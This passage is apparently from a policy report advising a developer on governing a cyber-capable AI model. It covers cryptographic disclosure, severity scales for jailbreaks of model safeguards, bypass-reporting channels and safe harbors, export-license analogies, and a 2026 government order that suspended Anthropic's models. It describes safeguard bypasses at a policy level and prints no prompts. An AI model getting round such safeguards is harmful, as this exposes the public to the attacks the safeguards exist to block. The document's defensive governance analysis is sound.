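The public learned much less. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, calls the disclosure "messy and confusing". Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards, and people online speculated that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days. Anthropic had also recently published unrelated papers on theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum methods, which unintentionally added to the confusion.

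Withholding the attack seems right, since publishing it would help attackers long before most organizations could replace their cryptography. It is harder to decide whether to name the affected methods. Project Zero can safely announce that it has reported a flaw in a phone's media software, because everyone assumes such software has flaws. But a mathematician who learns that a particular piece of mathematics has a weakness knows where to look. The government urged a general move to the new standards, which gives defenders something to do without identifying the weak point but doesn't help a bank with 1,000 systems decide which to replace first.

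Secrecy also has a drawback here. Someone who records encrypted messages today can read them later if the encryption is broken, and replacing the encryption next year won't protect messages already recorded. When a weakness is kept secret, the organizations that most urgently need to replace their encryption may be the least aware of the reason.

A deadline for publishing the method would make little sense in such a case, but Halden could commit to having an outside group of cryptographers examine the finding every 90 days and decide whether withholding it still does more good than harm. At the start, it should publish the month of discovery and a hash of the finding. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld their discovery dates, so outsiders cannot judge how long defenders waited for the warning. The month alone would probably give an attacker little help.

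The companies argue against slowing this research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that a slowdown wouldn't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses and not to rely on secrecy for long.

### Grading a safeguard bypass

Halden will also receive reports about Lantern itself. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government issued an export order before the two sides had agreed on how serious the bypass was. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new.

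Anthropic then published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, had proposed a similar assessment a few days earlier, but with the government doing the assessing. Each proposal has four axes, and three of them roughly match:

| Question about the bypass | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
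|---|---|---|
| How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| On how many different tasks does it work? | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| How easily can other people obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | None |
| Does it work only for a single exchange, or also for long tasks the model does by itself? | None | Depth |

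On Anthropic's scale, a reviewer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops there and rates the bypass level 0.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if the bypass has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if nobody can block the bypass soon, but they can't lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to convince itself that a milder rating is right when a serious one would be embarrassing.

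The capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is again Log4Shell, which every scanner now detects. With made-up scores, a bypass that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 might get 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth because it works on only one flaw, 3 for ease of weaponization and 1 for discoverability, for a total of 8. Today the same bypass would get 0 for capability gain and be level 0, even if it was so widely available online that it scored the maximum for discoverability.

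This is compatible with the rule against lowering a score if the floor applies only within one assessment, and a later assessment starts again from the tools available by then. Halden should write that into its rules and allow a new assessment only when a reviewer can name the tool that has caught up. Otherwise, someone could get around the floor by immediately reassessing an inconvenient level 3.

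The floor also doesn't prevent a reviewer from choosing low scores in the first place. On the discoverability axis, a bypass that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0, while one that is already public gets the full score. This is a reasonable measure of current risk, but a researcher who reports a bypass quietly may get a lower rating, and so a slower fix, than one who posts it online.

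Project Zero avoids this problem by ignoring severity when it sets deadlines. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw does to users but not how likely attackers are to find it. Halden could apply the same reasoning by using severity only to decide how quickly it acts. After 30 days, reporters could publish a summary of any bypass, whatever its severity, but leave out the prompts that make it work.

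Anthropic has made a few commitments about its response. For the most severe class, such as a bypass that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and it will notify the government of significant bypasses. But it set no times for the lower levels, where most reports will probably fall. Halden could use these:

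| Level | Reply to the reporter | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Five business days | None required; the reporter may publish a summary at once |
| 1 or 2 | Three business days | An improved safeguard within 30 days |
| 3 | 24 hours | A temporary block within three days |
| 4 | One hour | A temporary block the same day, or a pause of the affected capability until there is one |

Work on a common scale has since expanded beyond Anthropic and its partners. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A common scale would let governments compare one developer's "high" rating with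 another's, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone outside the companies the power to check a rating.

### Who receives the report and who judges it

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers judge reports about their own models. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to rate a successful bypass as minor. Both authors find bypasses themselves, so they have a stake in the matter, but their account of the reporting channels is specific.

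According to them, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report bypasses in August 2026. Both companies ran bounty programs for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, but researchers had to be accepted in advance and sign a nondisclosure agreement that covered even bypasses the developer had already fixed. It was unclear whether researchers could tell another developer whose model had the same weakness. Barton-Cooper once emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a bypass that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

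Anthropic's newer program for cybersecurity bypasses of Fable 5 is better. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected developers and publish at a time Anthropic agrees to. On HackerOne, the platform that hosts its reporting programs, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a flaw to anyone until they have its written confirmation, but the clause sets no deadline for that confirmation. Anthropic should accept a deadline, since it is about to impose a 30-day one on other people's software.

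Researchers also lack a clear safe harbor. Testing a model for harmful answers usually violates the usage terms, and many companies exclude bypasses from the security programs that offer researchers legal protection. Halden's consequence schedule would make this worse, because it prescribes termination for deliberate misuse, which finding a bypass can look like. Halden should therefore promise not to penalize or sue testers who stop once they've proven the bypass, report it within 72 hours, don't use the output against anyone and keep the working prompts private. Customers whom Halden catches before they report the bypass shouldn't be able to claim this protection.

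Having an outside body rate bypasses would address the conflict of interest more directly. CNAS wants two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA, to do this. They would receive reports, reproduce each bypass, test it on other companies' models, rate it and authorize publication. Responses would range from a patch to cutting off public access. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearinghouse that would do much the same work. It would also pay researchers from a fund that developers contribute to, and publish how often bypasses occur and how long fixes take.

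The CERT Coordination Center, which has brokered fixes between researchers and software makers since 1988, is a precedent for handling flaws in AI systems. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that submits reports about AI systems through the center's process. Developers don't have to respond to them.

The government can see classified information about attackers, and developers can't easily ignore the government. But it may overreact to an ambiguous report, and foreign researchers may not want to give working bypasses to an intelligence agency. They would find a clearinghouse easier to trust, although it would depend on the developers' money. Whichever body collected the reports would also hold working bypasses for every major model, making it an obvious target for thieves.

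An independent body seems better suited to routine grading, with immediate notice to the government for levels 3 and 4. Until one exists, Halden could adopt another suggestion from Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A researcher who disputes a rating would take it to an outside expert, and Halden could overrule the expert only if a senior executive signed the decision and Halden included it in published statistics.

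### Where the analogy fails

A software patch can usually remove a flaw without making the program worse, but repairing a safeguard means adjusting a classifier's estimate of which requests are dangerous. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April.

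Halden therefore needs to define "fixed". It could count a bypass as fixed when fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeed on a test set that includes variations the reporter didn't send. The reporter or the clearinghouse should choose some of those variations, since a classifier may learn to recognize little beyond the original wording. Even after a fix, publishing the prompts could help somebody find another variation that works, so Halden's reporters would publish only a summary.

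In one respect, bypasses are easier to deal with than software flaws. Lantern runs on Halden's servers, so an improved safeguard protects everyone at once without hospitals having to install anything. Halden can also switch off a capability while it works on the fix. Short deadlines are therefore more realistic for a hosted model than for software on millions of separate machines, but these advantages don't apply to a model whose weights are public.

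But the ease of repair also removes one of the main reasons to publish. A software maker has to announce a patch so that users will install it. Halden could repair Lantern, or decide not to, without telling anyone, and its customers would see no difference. Other developers whose models have the same weakness would not hear about it.

Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before most of their customers and competitors, so they could start planning to replace their own systems earlier. There is no sign that either company misused this advantage, and nobody would benefit if they left their own systems weak. But a company that sells security products and holds thousands of unreported flaws could protect itself before others, or use what it knows to win customers.

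Google faces a similar temptation with Project Zero, and keeps the team's detailed reports from most of its staff until publication, except when the flaw is in a Google product. Halden should do the same. Its research team would log everyone who reads an unpublished finding, and its sales staff would never see one. If a finding affects Halden's own systems, the research team would tell Halden's security team on the same day that Halden warns other organizations.

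Reporters can't keep bypass reports from the developer in this way, because only the developer can repair the safeguard. They should therefore send the report to the developer and a copy to the clearinghouse on the first day. On the 30th day, the clearinghouse would try the bypass again and publish whether it still works.

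## Borrowing conditions from export licensing

Halden wants the hospital-software firm to have Lantern but not to pass it on or use it for something else. Governments have the same problem with goods such as centrifuges and infrared cameras, and many use export licenses to deal with it. An export license is government permission to send a controlled item to a named user for a named purpose, often with conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licenses for dual-use goods, software and technology.

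### How a license works

Suppose an American company wants to sell an infrared camera to a university in Chile. It looks up the camera on the Commerce Control List, which describes each controlled item in technical terms and gives the reasons for controlling it. A chart then shows whether those reasons require a license for Chile. The company must also check who will receive the camera and what they will do with it. Certain users and uses, such as missile programs, can require a license even when the item and the country don't. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also privately notify a company, through an is-informed letter, that it needs a license for specified transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that such letters have usually concerned particular buyers of chips and chipmaking equipment in China.

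If the sale needs a license, the company names the buyer, any intermediaries and the final user, and describes the intended use. Several departments may review the application, and the regulations allow 90 days to decide it or refer it to the president. A license normally lasts four years and covers only the transactions in the application, much as Halden's approval letter covers only the work it describes. The license's conditions might forbid resale or limit who may operate the camera. The company must send those conditions in writing to everyone they apply to.

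The buyer may also have to sign an end-use statement, which describes its business and what it will do with the item. On the standard American form, the buyer promises to tell the exporter promptly if its plans change. Halden could ask an officer of the firm to sign the same statement at admission and again every year. A false statement would then be a breach even if nobody could prove misuse.

A company may need an export license to show controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States. This is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's country.

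### Warning signs, records and inspections

A seller can't protect itself by not asking questions. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. BIS publishes a list of red flags, which include a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business, such as sophisticated lasers for a small bakery, and a buyer who turns down routine installation and training. A seller that sees a red flag has to resolve it before shipping.

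Halden could copy this definition of knowledge almost word for word. Without it, a manager at the hospital-software firm who suspected that an engineer was scanning a competitor could avoid the 72-hour reporting duty by not looking at the logs. The usage terms should also give the customer its own list of red flags, such as an employee asking for exploits unrelated to any current project, and require it to report any sign of diversion.

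The law may not let everyone pass such reports on to the government. In June 2026 two congressmen, including Josh Gottheimer, who had objected to Glasswing's confidentiality rule, proposed a bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Halden can reduce the uncertainty by having customers consent to such reports in their contracts, though consent won't override every privacy law.

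Exporters must keep their records for five years and produce them when BIS asks. Halden's contracts require customers to keep authorization records and test logs for only two years. Two years seems enough for most customers, since logs full of unfixed flaws are a target for thieves. Halden could still require five years for the authorization records, which are short and cost little to store.

BIS also sends officials to check buyers, either before it grants a license or after the goods arrive. If they can't confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine, BIS may put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes further trade harder. A developer can write similar checks into its contracts. Halden might choose ten of its 200 members at random each year and send an independent auditor to compare their authorization records with their logs. Halden could suspend a member that refused the audit, but couldn't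 enter the member's premises to carry it out anyway.

### Penalties and voluntary self-disclosure

Criminal penalties for willful violations of US export law reach $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The statute sets the fixed sum at $300,000, and adjustments for inflation had raised it to $374,474 by 2025. BIS can also bar a company from taking part in exports at all, which for some companies would be worse than the fine.

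A company that reports its own violation before the government learns of it from someone else can expect a smaller penalty. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's penalty guidance, the starting figure is roughly halved. The agency says in *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* that it encourages these reports partly because they can reveal other violations.

The difference in practice can be much larger. Long (2026), in *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose*, compares penalties of $500,000 for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and $1 million for Teledyne FLIR, which both disclosed, with about $252.5 million for the equipment maker Applied Materials, which didn't. Adjusting for the size of the cases narrows the gap. GlobalFoundries paid about 3% of the value of the goods it had shipped without a license (about $17 million), while Applied Materials paid about twice the value of its shipments. Even that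 comparison overstates the benefit of disclosure, because GlobalFoundries had made a data-entry error and the conduct at Applied Materials was more serious.

Halving a penalty may not be enough to persuade a firm to report itself. Suppose a firm discovers a breach for which Halden would impose a penalty that would cost it $500,000. If Halden detects 30% of such breaches and acts on 90% of those, staying silent costs the firm $135,000 on average. Reporting costs $250,000 if Halden halves the penalty, so a firm that cares only about money will stay silent. To make reporting less expensive than silence, Halden would have to reduce the penalty to below 27% of the full amount.

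Alternatively, Halden could punish concealment more heavily. If it doubled the penalty for a firm that knew about the breach and hid it, silence would cost $270,000 on average, slightly more than reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) moved in this direction by revising the rules on self-disclosure so that a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation now counts against a company.

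Under Halden's consequence schedule, a firm that reports its own violation receives the next milder response. This is generous when a warning replaces a tier reduction, but may not be when a 60-day tier reduction replaces a 90-day suspension. Halden should therefore add a rule that deliberate concealment brings the next harsher response.

Halden can't copy the fines as easily, because American courts generally treat a contract payment set far above any reasonable estimate of the loss as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. Halden could claim compensation and perhaps the profit from a breach, but a clause demanding twice the value of every misused account would probably fail.

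### What a contract can copy

Halden can write most parts of an export license into a contract, but a contract binds only those who sign it, while the government's powers apply to everyone in its jurisdiction.

| Element | US export rules | What a developer can copy | What only a state can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | A public list of controlled items, with technical definitions | A list of restricted activities, with examples | A list that binds every company |
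| Destination | License requirements that vary by country | Refusing or limiting service in named countries | Trade measures against countries that tolerate diversion |
| End user | The names of all parties to the sale | Checks on the organization, its owners and each user | Intelligence about hidden owners |
| End use | A signed statement of purpose | The same statement, renewed yearly | Prosecution for lying to the government |
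| Conditions | Limits on use and transfer, which the exporter passes on in writing | Similar limits, with a right to enforce them against a reseller's customers | Duties for people who signed nothing |
| Warning signs | A duty to resolve red flags before shipping | A duty to investigate them and report diversion within 72 hours | Legal protection for companies that report |
| Records | Five years, with copies on request | Authorization records for five years and test logs for two | Subpoenas, and punishment for destroying evidence |
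| Audits | Official visits before and after shipment | Random audits, with suspension for refusal | Searches under a warrant |
| Self-disclosure | A lower penalty | A milder response, and a harsher one for concealment | Leniency from prosecutors |
| Barred parties | Public lists of people and companies | Screening applicants against those lists, and excluding former violators | A ban that every exporter must obey |
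| Penalties | Fines, prison and loss of export privileges | Loss of access, and compensation | Prison, and fines far above the loss |

Screening against the US government's lists is the easiest of these to copy, because the government publishes a free search tool that combines them. Halden should run every applicant and its owners through the tool at admission, and every member again each night, since the government can add a company to a list after Halden has approved it.

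### How the 2013 Wassenaar controls caught defenders

Defining the controlled item is harder than copying the form of an export license. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on common control lists, added controls related to "intrusion software". The members wanted to control the trade in spyware, which companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had been selling to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

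Their definition covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, if it also took or changed data or made a program run instructions supplied from outside. This describes spyware, but also many ordinary exploits, including those researchers write to convince a software maker that a flaw is real.

The drafters had tried to spare researchers by leaving intrusion software itself off the list. They instead controlled the tools for producing, operating and delivering it, and the technology for developing it. But a good report of a software flaw often explains how to develop an exploit, and penetration testers routinely use tools that produce and deliver exploits.

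The version BIS proposed in May 2015 would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada. BIS also planned to deny licenses by default for products that supported zero-day exploits. It received nearly 300 comments, many from security companies and researchers. They objected that someone who found a flaw in a foreign product might need a license to explain it to the maker, and that an American company might need one to discuss an attack with its own staff abroad. Google warned that it could need thousands of licenses, perhaps tens of thousands. The same year, Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of uncertainty about how Japan had applied the controls.

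BIS didn't adopt the proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged in vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Both exemptions depend largely on the recipient, who must be responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the fix. They therefore cover a researcher who explains an exploit to the software's maker, but not one who sells it to a broker.

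The American rule followed in October 2021 and took effect in March 2022. It controls the tools and technology but creates an exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send them to most countries without applying for a license. The exception is narrower for government users in countries such as China. It doesn't apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item against a system without authorization from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

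The original controls were of some use. Because they required a license, Italy was able to revoke Hacking Team's general export license in 2016. But the controls also covered many of the people who protect victims of spyware, and a working American rule came more than eight years after the first definition.

OpenAI made a similar mistake in its August 2026 addendum. A definition based on technique will nearly always cover defenders too, because they use the same techniques as attackers. A better definition starts, as Halden's authorization clause does, with facts that distinguish the two, such as whether the owner agreed and who received the result.

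Halden could also test its definitions before they take effect. It could ask 20 working defenders to describe five routine tasks each, then have a lawyer who didn't write the terms mark every task the terms would forbid. If the lawyer marked 15 of the 100 tasks, Halden would know what to rewrite. BIS got much the same information from public comments, but only after other countries had begun applying the definition. By then, changing it required all the members to agree.

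### A border crossed once and a service used all day

An exporter usually can't retrieve a camera after it has crossed the border, so it makes sense to spend weeks checking the buyer first. Halden can switch off Lantern in a second, so it can accept somewhat more doubt about applicants if it keeps monitoring them after admission.

A license for each use would also be impossible. Halden receives a million requests a day, while BIS handles roughly 40,000 license applications in a typical year. Licensing each user wouldn't be much easier. If a fifth of Halden's 20,000 users were foreign nationals who each needed a license, Halden would have to file 4,000 applications, and some of those users would change jobs before BIS decided on theirs.

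The facts behind an approval also change faster. A camera usually stays in the laboratory that bought it, but a user of Lantern can scan their firm's own code and then a competitor's product an hour later. Officials can't learn about that change from the application, however thoroughly they review it.

Export law also has approvals for continuing relationships, so this contrast can be exaggerated. One license can cover many shipments over four years. Under BIS's Validated End-User program, approved foreign companies can receive specified items without separate licenses if they keep records and accept visits from American officials. This program is a better model for Halden than a single-shipment license. Halden would approve the organization and its use once, then rely on logs and audits, and require a new approval when the use changes.

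Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, addresses a continuing service, the rental of computing power. Chinese companies that can't buy the most advanced American chips had been able to rent time on them in data centers elsewhere. The rule requires a license to send such chips to a data center if the exporter knows the data center will provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that starts serving such a company later needs a license at that point, even though the chips haven't moved. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

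The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is the combined performance of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading one customer's computing across several connected buildings. Data centers that already served such customers need a license by mid-February 2027 to continue.

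Halden should copy two parts of this rule. It should ask who ultimately owns each applicant as well as where the applicant is registered, and add up the activity of firms with the same owner when it applies usage limits or counts flags.

### Whether remote access is an export

The November rule controls the sale and use of chips. Someone in another country who uses an American model on American servers receives only answers, and for years BIS held that remote access to software isn't an export if no source code or technology is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces this view to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the agency's website in June. Under that reading, Halden could let a foreign firm use Lantern without a license as long as the model's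 files stayed in the United States. The June 2026 order against Anthropic departed from that reading by requiring a license for access to a model.

If Lantern sends a user in another country an explanation of how to build an exploit, that text might itself count as controlled technology under the intrusion software rule. The exception for cybersecurity exports would cover many such cases, but Halden's lawyers should check which ones it leaves out, particularly those involving foreign government customers.

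November's rule also removed the specific control on the weights of advanced AI models. The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025 as part of a larger rule, which the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce. A company that wants to send a model's weights abroad must still check the general restrictions on users and uses.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network if the secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill itself doesn't require any licenses. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules but wouldn't need their approval.

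Under the bill's definition, the user must be somewhere other than where the item is, but needn't be abroad. A Canadian engineer in Ohio who used a server in Virginia could therefore fall under it. If the department applied the power to models, Halden would need to know which of its users were foreign nationals. Halden could require customers to keep that information and produce it only if it becomes legally required. Collecting 20,000 people's nationalities now would create a privacy risk, and Halden has no current use for the data.

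The bill's existence is some evidence that the department lacks this power today, as Mayer Brown argues. Its Senate sponsors also say that the current statute doesn't explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). This evidence isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has.

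The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*), and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. Senators McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version in December 2025 with one more senator from each party. Neither version has become law.

The Remote Access Security Act could still pass as part of the annual defense bill. In July, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed three export-control measures that senators planned to add to that bill, and the Act wasn't among them. On 5 December, Banks said export-control legislation from McCormick was "baked into that bill as well", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He didn't name the legislation, so it isn't clear whether he meant the Act.

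## When a government controls access or is itself the customer

Even if Halden writes good rules for Lantern, a government can take away its control over who uses the model. In June 2026, while Congress was still considering whether export law should cover remote access, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models. Three months earlier, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had excluded Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. A developer therefore needs terms for governments that decide who may use a model or want to use it themselves.

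### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Anthropic would need a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

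The order took effect at once, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order didn't cover. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over a bypass like this, nobody could release a new one.

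The government's public reasons were general. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials feared military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse the models. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Suspected access by a China-linked group was reportedly another reason.

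Officials had reason to worry, because a broad enough bypass of Fable 5 would have given the public the abilities of Mythos 5. But Anthropic found that much weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, the reported bypass was a poor reason for the order, though the government may have had other intelligence that it didn't share.

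After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. The list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Altman wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

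Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after shutting it down. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

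Halden could prepare for a similar order. If it can't tell which of its 20,000 users are foreign nationals, it has to cut them all off to exclude even 4,000. That is another reason for its customers to record their users' nationalities. Halden would still have to shut everyone out at first, but customers that could certify those nationalities might return within a day.

### Whether the order was lawful

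Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

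The regulation is an odd basis for a worldwide ban. Under the letter, a French engineer working in Ohio for an American bank needed a license, although France isn't one of the countries the regulation covers and the bank isn't an intelligence agency. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for seeing a risk, but says that using that risk to require a license for every foreign person is unprecedented.

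It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. The June order departed from the government's long-standing view of remote access, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the rule on deemed exports doesn't easily cover such access. That rule applies only to the "release" of technology or source code, and Fable 5's users never see its weights or code.

The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay counters that an engineer can also laboriously work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreign national that version as a deemed export. This comparison seems right for an engineer who asks a few questions a day, but it is less convincing for a laboratory that sends millions of prompts to build a copy.

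Other laws fit no better. The Treasury already uses its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred it from using those powers against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

Legion LegalTech, an American Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, confirms that the company dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access.

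No court therefore ruled on whether the order was lawful. This could easily happen again, because a 19-day order will usually end before a judge can decide a case about it. A developer can't plan on winning in court and should assume that another letter would have the same effect.

### The order against the five tests

The order did well on two of the tests for Halden's rules. The penalties were worth avoiding, since export violations can lead to prison, and Anthropic complied the same day. Officials could also have detected a breach fairly easily once the models were off for everyone, though this would have been much harder if Anthropic had tried to exclude only foreigners.

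The order failed on clarity because Lutnick didn't state what a model has to be able to do, or how badly its safeguards have to fail, before the department will act. Other developers couldn't tell whether their own models were next. Four House members, two from each party, raised this on 18 June in *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, and whether it had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

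Anthropic had little or no formal notice. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. If that request came before the letter, the order was less of a surprise than it looked. But a developer can't tell from a request to withdraw a model what it should repair.

The letter also didn't explain what would end the restrictions, which applied "until further notice". *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they would lift the controls once it had dealt with their security concerns. The company can't easily meet that condition if it doesn't know exactly what the concerns are. It also wasn't clear which official was responsible for ending the order. Lutnick had signed it, but the House members still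 had to ask who in the administration could restore access.

It is harder to judge whether the rule would survive political pressure. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic received a legal order, while OpenAI received a request. That difference fits the suspicion but is weak evidence for it, because OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-5.6 and officials could ask it to wait.

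As an emergency pause, the order might have been defensible for a few days. It needed a reason, a deadline and a way out, as Halden's own pauses do. If the Commerce Department had similar doubts about Lantern, a fairer letter could read:

> Halden needs a license to give foreign nationals access to Lantern, because testers bypassed its safeguards and completed an attack that no widely available model could. The test report is attached or available to a cleared Halden employee. The order takes effect in 48 hours, or at once if an attack is under way. It expires after 14 days unless the undersecretary renews it on new evidence. It ends sooner if government testers find that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts at the bypass succeed.

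A letter like this would hardly help an attacker, provided the report stayed private. The main burden on the government would be having to test other models before acting. In the Amazon case, officials might have learned from that test that the order was unnecessary.

### The executive order and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced models on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. It gave agencies until 1 August to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that a developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before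 releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government must protect the developer's secrets during that time, and the two may choose the trusted partners together.

All of this is voluntary. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order states that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that clause gives developers little protection because it limits only what agencies can do under the executive order, and Lutnick used export law in the June letter. A developer that declines to hand over a model now knows that the Commerce Department may require a license for it anyway.

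Officials finished the framework around the deadline and showed it to selected companies on 4 August, but didn't publish it. According to people interviewed for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Several offices share responsibility for the review.

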